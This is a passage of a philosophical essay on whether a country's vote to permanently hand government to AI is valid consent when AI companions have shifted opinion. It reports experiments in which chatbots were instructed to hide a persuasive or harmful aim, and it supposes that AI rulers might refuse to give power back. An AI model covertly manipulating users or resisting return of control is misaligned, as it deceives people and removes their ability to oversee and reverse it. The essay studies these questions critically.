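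*Consent in Clinical Research* (2018) reports that the most influential account of valid consent to research sets conditions that can be stated without referring to the researcher's conduct. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer proposed instead that consent is valid if the transaction is fair. In their example, described in PRIMR's *From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance*, researchers explain a trial properly, but some participants still think the doctor will pick the best treatment for them, when chance will decide. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful not to recognise these participants' consent, given that the information was adequate and the trial's balance of risks and benefits suited them.

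This view helps an innocent recipient more than one who notices the mistake. According to the encyclopedia, a doctor who sees that a patient misunderstands a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, even if everyone else understood the first explanation. If a jeweller accidentally prices a £5,000 ring at £50, the mistake is his own, but a customer who notices it can't claim that the jeweller agreed to sell the ring for £50.

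Whether a mistake invalidates consent also depends on what the mistake is about. A man who buys a house because he wrongly believes his sister is moving to the same street has still agreed to buy it, but a man who signs the contract thinking it is a one-year lease has not. A voter who wrongly believes the country could cancel the handover after a bad year is more like the second man, because she is mistaken about what she is agreeing to. The driver's mistake is harder to classify, because he knows the handover is permanent but expects government by AI to feel like an evening with his companion.

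Nobody can know in advance what life after a permanent handover would be like. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it radically changes what people know or who they are, and the encyclopedia reports several defences of consent to such experiences. According to one, consent is valid as long as the patient knows that she understands the matter poorly and so withholds judgment. The nurse could meet this condition if she voted yes while admitting that she didn't know what would follow. The driver may not meet it, because five years of good company have persuaded him that he already knows what AI is like.

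### Threats from a third party

In the surgeon's case, the person who made the threat also received the consent. Philosophers disagree about cases where one person makes the threat and another receives the consent. In Millum's example, a thug threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't stop him, and she asks the tattooist to go ahead. Millum thinks that her consent is invalid, since the thug has taken the decision from her, but that the tattooist may proceed because that is what she and the tattooist would reasonably decide together. The invalidity would still matter if the thug had made her give $500 to a stranger, because she could ask for the money back once she was safe.

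Miller and Wertheimer, whose view Millum rejects, think that consent can be valid despite a third party's threat, even if the person receiving the consent knows about the threat. Stephen Mallary and his colleagues compared a threat from a patient's husband to the pain of appendicitis. They saw it as a fact of the patient's life that she had to deal with and that the doctor was not responsible for. On this view, the person receiving consent can regard someone else's coercion as a natural misfortune.

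Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues that whether such coercion invalidates consent depends on the conduct of the person receiving the consent. He calls this view recipient-focused, in contrast to influence-focused views like Millum's, which assess the pressure regardless of who exerted it. The consent given to the tattooist is invalid if he took part in the threat. If he exploited the threat, for example by charging five times the usual price, only the consent to the extra money is invalid. Consent is also invalid if he refused to help when he could easily have ended the threat. For example, if the thug is his greatest fan and would back down after a phone call, a tattooist who refuses to call has put himself in a position much like the thug's.

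Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, reaches a similar result by arguing that the woman's consent is valid if the tattooist has offered her every option he owes her and none that reduces her autonomy and that he has a duty to withhold. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, think her consent is less than fully valid. In the cases they discuss, a man threatens to kill a woman unless she has sex with another man, who does so with her agreement in order to save her life. They believe that this second man acts permissibly but still wrongs her. Her consent was partly valid, so it weakened his duty not to have sex with her without removing it, and saving her life outweighed the duty that remained.

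These writers all discuss threats, and nobody threatens the driver, but their disagreement suggests what to ask about his case. On Millum's view, an influence must be both controlling and illegitimate to invalidate consent, and a companion whose makers have no aim for his politics does not seem to control his vote. On Kiener's view, we have to look at the recipient. If we extend partial validity to drift, whoever acted on the country's yes would need both that yes and some other weighty reason, such as averting a disaster. This compromise is attractive to people who think the vote counts for something but does not settle the matter. But Bajaj and Tomlin's argument starts from the wrong that the thug does to his victim, so anyone extending it to drift would have to show what corresponds to that wrong when nobody has been threatened.

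### Who receives a country's consent

A patient consents to a particular surgeon, but it is less clear whom a country gives permission to when it votes for a handover. One candidate is the government, which would need permission to transfer its own powers. It may have had nothing to do with the companions, in which case it resembles the tattooist. But it chooses the wording and date of the vote. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that political manipulation can work by arranging a situation without changing anyone's mind, as when a chairperson puts votes in the order that favours the result she wants. A minister could watch the polls drift for five years without interfering, then call the referendum a week after an AI system had found a popular new cancer treatment. The minister would then have steered the vote through its timing, even though the drift in opinion was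 unsteered.

The developers that would supply the governing systems also sold the companions, so they cannot call themselves third parties to their own products. But a different company might win the contract to govern, and it would be in the same position as the government.

AI systems could receive permission only if they can have duties. It makes no sense to give a landslide permission to cross a field. If the systems can't have duties, the voters' permission goes to the people who install them. If they are agents with duties, they have to consider what they know. A governing system that had read the companions' records would know more than any minister about how the agreement came about, so it would have reason to question whether it may rely on that agreement, even if an earlier model had those conversations.

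### Knowing, profiting and failing to prevent

Opponents of the handover can argue that the developers, at least, have no right to rely on the vote. The developers knew from their own trials that companions shift opinion. They earned money from the companions and will earn more from governing. They could also have prevented the drift, for example by designing companions that told people about it. These charges need to be assessed separately because they don't all support the same conclusion.

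Knowledge can change what a recipient may do. Millum imagines a surgeon who discovers that a patient she innocently believed capable of deciding doesn't understand his operation. She may no longer go ahead, and she plausibly also has to look for a suitable person to decide for him and try to explain the choice at a level he can follow. Suspicion creates duties too. In another of Millum's cases, a woman in rural Nigeria joins a study after asking her husband. The researchers have to find out more about how the couple make decisions, because he may have threatened her or merely talked it over with her. Developers with worrying trial results would likewise have to investigate before the vote.

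But the surgeon has to stop because of a fault in the consent that would be there even if she didn't know about it. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, discusses a man who owes his bodyguard money. If the man hired him because somebody was threatening him, the bodyguard knows this and profits from the danger. Enoch takes it for granted that the man's consent is valid and that the money is the bodyguard's. So a recipient can know that pressure led to an agreement, and gain from it, without losing the right to rely on it.

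By itself, the developers' profit is the weakest of the charges against them, since surgeons earn their living from infections without wronging their patients. Kiener distinguishes getting an advantage from taking advantage, and says that merely benefiting from what a coercer has forced on someone isn't exploitation. The developers would come closer to exploitation if they used the public's warmth towards AI to add terms the voters hadn't asked for, such as immunity from lawsuits or a ban on any later referendum. By analogy with the overpriced tattoo, the vote might then permit AI systems to run the hospitals without permitting the immunity.

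The most serious charge against the developers is that they failed to prevent the drift, but showing that they foresaw it isn't enough to prove it. A landlord in a rainy country can predict that his foreign tenants will stop minding the weather and renew their leases. He could warn them every autumn, but he does no wrong by keeping quiet. Kiener's tattooist is at fault because he had a duty to rescue the woman from a beating when he could easily do so. Blaming the developers on the same grounds requires showing that the voters needed rescuing, and the country's argument is partly about whether coming to like AI rule was bad for them.

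However, developers make the AI that drives the change, and people can owe more care over what they make than over what they merely witness. Suppose a locksmith carelessly leaves his customers' spare keys on a bus, and they then hire him to change their locks. He didn't plan this, and the customers do want new locks. They have validly allowed him to drill into their doors, but most of us would think that they needn't pay him. In a case of Wertheimer's that Kiener quotes, a driver whose car is stuck agrees to pay an extortionate $200 for a tow. She, too, may well have given permission for the work without binding herself to pay the full amount.

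Given this distinction, voters may have permitted AI systems to start governing, so that developers don't wrong them by starting, without binding themselves to let the systems continue. A developer whose negligence helped produce the yes vote could act on it while voters still agreed, but couldn't hold them to it if they changed their minds. That would be enough for a trial handover, but not for a permanent one, which requires the vote to be binding.

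### Williams and acceptance that a power produces

So far the question has been whether the recipient did something wrong. Bernard Williams proposed a principle about power instead. People's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power doesn't count in the justification's favour if that power produced the acceptance. He had in mind societies where people at the bottom believe the story that justifies their place because the people at the top have power over what they believe.

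The principle doesn't mention a planner and doesn't seem to require one. Members of a low caste may accept their rank because of marriage customs, temple rules and village gossip that nobody designed for the purpose, but the power of the higher castes still explains why they accept it. If a power would have produced acceptance whether or not it deserved any, the acceptance is no evidence that the power deserves it, even if nobody intended to produce it.

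The principle requires that coercive power already exist and that it cause the acceptance. Before the referendum, the companions can't coerce anybody, since the driver could cancel his subscription tomorrow. The authority voters are asked to approve doesn't exist yet. Read strictly, the principle does not count against the referendum. One could stretch it by saying that the developers already have great influence over what people hear every evening, and that the vote would turn this influence into rule. But influence isn't coercion, and a principle that treated them alike would also forbid a popular broadcaster to cite its popularity when applying to renew its licence. Williams himself saw that it is difficult to say when a power has produced a belief in the relevant sense.

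After the handover, the principle applies much more directly. AI systems with the power to enforce laws would also run the schools and probably much of the news. If children who grew up under them approved of them in a vote thirty years later, that approval would be a product of the power it was supposed to justify. Democracies also teach their children to approve of democracy. Williams thought it relevant whether people would keep a belief after learning how they came to hold it, and democratic citizens can read many hostile histories of their own schooling. AI rulers who allowed such histories might also pass this test.

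A defender of the handover can also reply that the principle confuses evidence with permission. When the woman with the infected leg signs the form, she is giving the surgeon permission to amputate, not evidence that amputation is good medicine. She could give that permission even if she knew nothing about medicine. If the referendum works the same way, voters' acceptance might permit AI rule even if it proves nothing about the merits of AI rule. This reply succeeds for decisions that concern only the person who makes them. It is weaker for a referendum, because the winning side claims to authorise a government over everyone else.

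### A yes that binds everyone for good

The standard for valid consent seems to rise with what is at stake. A busy nurse doesn't have to explain the remote risks of a needle prick at length to a patient who doesn't know them, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas a surgeon has to explain much more. Far more is at stake in a permanent change of government for a whole country. So a one-sided impression of AI that wouldn't invalidate the purchase of an AI companion might invalidate a vote to hand government over to AI.

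The obvious way to raise the standard is to demand a larger majority, but that would do little against drift. If the odds of support go on growing by 1% a week, as in the earlier calculation, the number of weeks needed to get from 60% to a two-thirds majority is

$$\frac{\ln(2/1.5)}{\ln 1.01}\approx 29$$

Support would take about 70 weeks to reach three-quarters and about three and a half years to reach 90%. All these estimates assume that enough people are persuadable. Holding two referendums a year apart would protect the country from a passing enthusiasm, but if opinion drifted steadily, the second would pass by a larger margin than the first. Improving the quality of the agreement would do more good. Officials could tell voters how opinion had shifted, correct common mistakes about what the handover involves, and make companions available that argue against it.

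Even if the majority's consent is valid, four in ten voters might say no. A surgeon can't operate on ten patients just because six of them agree. We still accept majority decisions in politics, partly because a country that needed unanimity could hardly decide anything, and partly because the losers can win next time. A permanent handover would remove that chance, leaving the dissenters under a government they hadn't consented to and could never vote out. The majority's consent therefore can't be what makes the handover permissible.

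People not yet born will have no vote on the handover, but their lack of consent may not be a reason to oppose it. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to the consent of future generations rest on confusion, and that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict inherited genetic changes. If he is right and the point carries over to the handover, opponents should argue that it would harm future people or violate their rights, without also objecting that those people did not consent.

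The permanence of the handover is a problem even for those who vote yes. Millum points out that when someone has innocently acted on invalid consent, the invalidity matters more if the consequences can be reversed. The stranger with the woman's $500 can give it back, but if he has already spent it, it is no longer clear that he ought to repay her. No one could give back a country's power to govern itself if the systems that held it refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that democracies let voters delegate many decisions but don't let them sign away their right to vote, and that nobody can validly consent to slavery. It suggests that the right not to enter a clinical trial one can never leave may be inalienable too. On that view, consent to a permanent handover would be invalid whether people's attitudes had changed through open argument or through drift.

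According to the entry, "waiveable waivers" are easier to accept. With such a waiver, a patient asks the doctor to decide for her unless she says that she wants control back. A country could similarly hand over some decisions to AI for five years at a time. Drifted consent would then be much less dangerous, because people who had come to want AI rule for poor reasons could find out what it was like and change their minds.

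This also helps explain why yes and no should be treated differently, even though people's reluctance may be as unsteered as their enthusiasm. According to the encyclopedia, a patient's refusal of an intervention in her body often stands even when she lacks the capacity or information to authorise it. A refusal doesn't need to meet the conditions for valid consent, because it doesn't give anyone permission. The comparison is imperfect, since human governments also rule over people who never agreed to them, and refusing a better government also harms people. But a country that refuses a handover this year can still accept one next year, whereas it couldn't undo a permanent handover.

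Renewable terms bring back Williams's worry, though. By the third or fourth renewal, the AI systems would have been running schools, benefits and broadcasting for fifteen or twenty years, and their influence would be partly responsible for a yes vote. To keep later votes independent, people might have to retain control of schools and news, and so hand over less than the referendum proposed.

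## Unsteered change and deliberate persuasion compared

People who don't drift into an opinion usually get it from someone who wants them to hold it, such as a parent, a party or an advertiser. Since no vote is free of influence, a yes vote that results from drift should be compared with one that results from deliberate persuasion. When the persuasion is open argument, the resulting attitudes are more the voters' own than drifted ones in nearly every respect. A covert campaign wrongs voters in ways that drift doesn't, but a country may find it easier to expose and answer than drift.

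| | Open argument | Covert campaign | Engagement ranking | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do voters get reasons for the handover? | Yes, and reasons against | Yes, with false evidence about who believes them | Only if reasons hold viewers | Hardly ever |
| Can they see the source and answer it? | Yes | Not until someone exposes it | They see the clips but not why they got them | They see the companion, but it has made no case |
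| Are they subject to another's will? | Barely, since they can reject the reasons | Yes | No | No |
| Who is accountable? | The advocates | The company, if caught | The platform, for carelessness at most | The makers, for carelessness at most |
| How alike do their mistakes become? | Least alike, if they hear both sides | Very alike | Alike, if the same clips win everywhere | Very alike, if a few models serve everyone |
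| Can they notice the change and undo it? | Yes, by arguing again | Partly, after exposure | With difficulty | With great difficulty |

Some of these entries are less secure than they look, including the advantage of open argument.

### When reasons come faster than anyone can weigh them

Open argument gives voters reasons to weigh, but that helps little if the reasons arrive too fast. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which either an AI or a human tried to persuade people over text chat. The experiments involved 6,923 people and six commercial models. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared their change of opinion with that of people who had chatted to a bot about something non-political.

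The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research each. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

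The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the further opinion moved, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 per 14-minute conversation. Accuracy mattered much less. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

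None of the proposals concerned AI rule, and nobody was there to answer the AI, so these were not open arguments like the imaginary country's. But they weaken the assumption that people who hear an argument weigh it. A voter who changes her mind after hearing 37 claims she can't check has been given reasons, yet she may have weighed them little more than the nurse weighed her clips. If both sides campaign with AI, each side's claims at least get a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the models could then favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a referendum on the handover, some of those companies would be hoping to win the contract. Open argument remains better than drift as long as someone on the other side has the motive and time to find the false claims.

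### What exposure does to a persuader

Someone can expose a covert campaign, but lawmakers have concentrated on revealing whether the speaker is a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Such notices seem to do little to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects (2025)* reports an experiment in which written messages shifted participants' views of policies by 9.74 points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human author made no significant difference to the size of the shift, even though 94.6% of the participants who saw one believed it.

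*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more informative notice on 1,500 British adults. Each participant chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The bot was instructed to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the same label with the bot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

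The label probably failed because at least 98% of every group already knew they had been talking to an AI. People who had seen the instructions argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. But they still showed half the effect, even though they had just read that the bot was meant to persuade them and had been told not to admit it. A leak would therefore weaken a covert campaign without fully restoring the opinions voters would otherwise have had.

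Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, exposed the tactics during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on everyday matters such as managing money, and the AI was secretly instructed to push them towards a harmful conclusion. For 238 of them, the chat window began flagging manipulative messages after the third reply and offered to explain each tactic and the hidden aim behind it. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the AI's goal, compared with 15.3 for the other participants, so the flags cut the shift by 78%. The people who saw the flags still challenged the AI's motives in fewer than one message in twenty.

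The flags were accurate because the researchers had made the AI write down its tactic before each reply, and the interface read that plan. A covert campaign would not reveal its plans this way. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The study also lasted only one session, so it can't show whether people would keep heeding the flags.

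Both kinds of disclosure work by revealing an aim, but the makers of the bus driver's companion are not trying to change his politics. Software that read the companion's plans would find plans to ask about his knee and suggest a film. A notice could truthfully say that the companion is not trying to change his views on government, which might make him less careful. The makers could instead tell him that people who use such companions grow fonder of AI rule. None of these experiments tested a notice like that, and someone would have to measure the effect before one could be written.

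### Nobody to argue with

This supports people who worry more about drift than about propaganda. Journalists can expose a persuader, opponents can answer him and courts can fine him. When the covert campaign leaks, voters learn that hundreds of friendly fellow citizens were fake, and each voter can ask what she would think without them. The driver never makes a discovery like that, and his companion made no argument that anyone could rebut. If opponents of the handover held a meeting in his street, he might agree with most of what they said and still vote yes.

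On the other hand, nobody is working to sustain the drift in the way that the company behind the campaign would work to keep its gains. If a country taught the case for self-government in its schools, nobody would try to counteract the lessons, at least until the companions' makers took an interest. Drift through companions may therefore be harder to notice than a campaign but easier to counter once noticed.

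A company can be accountable for fixing a harm that nobody intended. If lead leaches from old pipes into a town's drinking water, the water company has to replace the pipes. A regulator could ask the makers of AI companions to change their product on the same grounds, without accusing them of wrongdoing. But it could hardly justify the punishments that a covert campaign deserves, and without that threat the makers have less reason to look for the problem themselves.

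The covert campaign usually damages a single voter's autonomy more than drift does. It gives her false evidence and subjects her to the will of people who hide from her. She may well disown her opinion if she learns how she formed it, whereas the driver might learn the whole history of his opinion and keep it. For a country over many years, drift may be worse, because it involves no secret that could leak and prompt people to reconsider their opinions.

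### Influence that would have happened anyway

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that unavoidable accidental influence doesn't by itself justify deliberate influence of the same kind, and it credits Douglass and Renzo with similar arguments. Jones, who shoved a rival for a job off a crowded underground train, can't excuse the shove just because some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, the company behind the covert campaign can't defend it just by pointing out that feeds and companions will change people's minds about AI anyway. The conclusion applies to both sides in the referendum, including an opponent of the handover who is alarmed by the drift and secretly pays for films about cruel robots.

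The subway argument doesn't show that accidental influence is harmless. If the train lurches at the same bend every morning, passengers can reasonably ask the railway to slow it down, even though nobody intends the lurch.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, ask whether deliberate and accidental influence are so different when someone can predict both. In their example, Carolyn manages a cafeteria and knows what customers will choose under every layout of the food, including the one that results if she does nothing. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she replies that she has to have some layout and can't help knowing its effects. The cafeteria then fires her, and staff who don't know these effects happen to recreate her layout. Her successor, James, knows as much as she did and leaves it alone.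 Ivanković and Moles think the customer's complaint against James is exactly as strong or as weak as his complaint against Carolyn.

They contrast both with Naïve Bill, who can predict the effect of only one layout. If he uses that layout, the customer does have a fair complaint, since Bill could have run the cafeteria without steering anybody. So controlling what a layout does to people requires both controlling the layout and being able to predict its effects. Their opponents reply that only an environment arranged on purpose can put people under another's control. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, also defends intentional nudges against the charge that their designers impose their will on others.

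If Ivanković and Moles are right, a change of opinion can stop being innocently unsteered even if nobody alters the product. Suppose good trials showed that a warm companion moves its users five points a year towards AI rule, and a cooler one only one point. A maker who then kept the warm version would be in James's position, and could no longer say that public opinion had nothing to do with its decisions. Makers don't have such evidence yet.

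The argument can also be used to excuse steering. If all that matters is what an arrangement does, a maker who chooses the warm version to win votes for the handover does nothing worse than one who keeps it knowing it will win them. That is hard to accept. Suppose Jones sees that a lurch is about to throw his rival out and could save him by holding out an arm, but keeps still because he wants the job. Most people would think almost as badly of him as if he had pushed. They would probably think less badly of a tired stranger who also saw it coming and didn't bother to help. So intentions seem to matter even when two people foresee the same result. In any case, the argument doesn't excuse the covert campaign, because its fake citizens would be objectionable whatever else voters were going to see.

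### How many independent opinions a country has

People who learn from the same source tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each voter's judgment of how well AI would govern is off by some amount, and that the errors of any two voters have a correlation of $r$ on average. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ judgments has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. Independent judgments would reach the same precision with only

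$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

people. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this way of counting to a paper that Clemen and Winkler published in 1985, on how quickly extra sources lose their value when they depend on one another.

With 1,000 voters and a correlation of only 0.05, the formula gives 1,000/50.95, or about 20. The result can never exceed $1/r$, so an electorate of forty million would also count as about 20. The chance of getting 600 or more heads in 1,000 coin tosses is less than one in a billion, but the chance of getting 12 or more in 20 tosses is about one in four. With errors this correlated, a 60% vote is weak evidence that the handover is a good idea, whatever the turnout.

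AI companions could easily produce a correlation of 0.05. If four models share the country's users equally, and a model's lean accounts for a fifth of the variation in users' errors, two voters picked at random have the same model one time in four, so their errors have an average correlation of 0.05. With eight independent models, the ceiling on the effective number of independent voters would rise from 20 to 40. If the same influence came from parents instead, and the 1,000 voters were 500 pairs of siblings, they would count as about 830 independent voters. But the eight models may not be independent, because companies train them on much the same text, and Broomell and Budescu found that judges' opinions are correlated largely because the evidence they look at is correlated.

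The covert campaign probably does worse, because everybody sees the same invented citizens and the company designs all of them to mislead in one direction. A correlation of 0.2 between voters' errors would leave the equivalent of about five independent judgments. Engagement ranking could produce strongly or weakly correlated errors, depending on whether the software finds one clip that works on nearly everybody or different clips for different viewers. Open argument can also produce shared errors, because everyone who watched the same debate may have believed the same false statistic. But opponents push voters' errors in opposite directions, so more of them cancel out.

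Nobody has measured $r$ for opinions about AI rule. Shared influence can make each person's judgment better, and 20 well-informed opinions may be better evidence than 1,000 ignorant ones. The formula also treats votes as evidence about whether the handover is wise, so it can't show whether those votes give permission for it.

### Comparison groups and waiting periods

Comparing companion users with people who have less exposure is the most direct way to find out whether companions change opinion. If companions converted 0.31% of the remaining opponents each week, as in the earlier calculation, support among users would rise from 10% to about 23% in the first year. A randomized trial that gave companions to one group and withheld them from another would need only about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. It would be harder to keep the second group from using companions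 for years while everybody around them has one.

This design would miss an idea that spreads from person to person. People without companions would pick it up from friends who had them, so opinions in both groups would shift together, and the trial would find no difference even as the whole country changed. Researchers could instead compare whole towns, introducing companions in some a few years later than in others. But neighbours influence one another, so the formula for correlated judgments applies here too. If the opinions of people in the same town have a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 people in ten towns provide about as much information as 170 independent participants.

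A waiting period before the vote would work better against a short campaign. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from their first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect on this group had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Requiring campaigning to stop ten months before the vote might therefore remove most of the effect of a single conversation.

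The driver has a conversation every evening, so his attitude has no chance to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A quiet period would test whether his attitude fades, but only if the companions were switched off too, and it would be cruel to take them away for ten months from people who have few other visitors. Even that might not undo the change. When researchers switched off X's ranking algorithm, users kept following the accounts it had led them to. An opinion that fades may also have been sound, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

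### An index of human influence

Sahoo proposes measuring how much of a country's culture is still in human hands. His index adds up four numbers between 0 and 1, using weights that sum to 1:

$$I=w_p\pi_p+w_s\pi_s+w_r\pi_r+w_d\pi_d$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the share of people's attention that goes to works made by humans, and $\pi_s$ is the share of decisions about what people see that humans make or can really overrule. $\pi_r$ is the share of people's social time spent with other people. For the driver, who spends three and a half hours a week with his companion and half an hour with his sister, it would be 0.125. $\pi_d$ is the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, capped at 1. If any of the four fell by more than a set number of points within a year, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would have to show that their products were not to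 blame.

A limit of five points a year would allow a steady loss of four points a year, which adds up to forty points in ten years. Sahoo also wants fixed warning levels, which would catch this kind of decline if nobody lowered them along the way. He acknowledges another weakness in the measure of variety. Suppose AI-made culture scores 1.6 for variety and human-made culture scores 2, so that $\pi_d$ is 0.8. If human culture narrows to 1.6, perhaps because people copy AI, $\pi_d$ rises to a perfect 1 even though the country has lost variety.

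Sahoo has not calculated the index for any country and leaves testing to future work. The index also measures where influence comes from, not what effect it has. A country where AI companions criticised AI rule would score the same as one where they made it seem natural, and a human-run propaganda ministry would not worsen the first three numbers. The index might still be a useful warning that most people are getting their culture from a few sources, which is when people's mistakes are most alike.

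### Whether people who have drifted can judge the drift

Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to rule on new kinds of cultural AI and to set the weights in the index. Members would be chosen by lot, with places reserved for cultural minorities and for different age groups, regions and income levels. Independent experts would advise the assemblies, whose decisions would bind regulators. An assembly that met before companions spread could judge them with attitudes they had not yet influenced. In the imaginary country, it would have had to meet five years ago to do so.

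If 60% of adults favour the handover, an assembly of 100 drawn by lot will contain about 60 supporters, and fewer than one such assembly in fifty would have a majority against. Drawing lots gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but it can't restore the opinions people held five years earlier. An assembly is still almost as good a source of evidence as the entire electorate. If people's judgments have a correlation of 0.05, its 100 members count as 17 independent judges, compared with 20 for the electorate. They can also do things that forty million voters can't, such as question the makers for a week and read the trial results.

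Whether the members' own drift disqualifies them depends on what they have to decide. Some of the questions are factual, such as how fast opinion moved and whether it moved further among people with companions. Someone who has come to like AI rule can still assess the data on these. The supporters among the members could also apply Colburn's test to their own view. Drift would be a bigger handicap if they had to decide whether the change was for the better, because they would be judging it with the changed attitudes. Those attitudes would also affect how they set the weights in the index. Members who saw nothing wrong with spending every evening with a companion might give $\pi_r$ a weight of zero.

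Reserving assembly seats for people who have never had an AI companion would help a little, though they live among people who have. Inviting a few members from countries where companions are rare would add a more distant view, along with the influences common in those countries. A written record might help more. Before companions went on sale, an assembly could state which changes in public opinion would worry it, such as support for permanent AI rule rising to 30% without public debate. A later assembly could overrule that statement but would have to explain why.

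The earlier assembly shouldn't have a veto, since a country would not want to be bound by every prejudice it once held. The record would only make people compare their current views with their earlier ones, which the driver never did with the views he held during his thirty years in the union. Polls such as the Blue Rose survey can partly substitute for that record. They would be more useful to a later assembly if pollsters also asked people what they would consider a bad reason for changing their minds.
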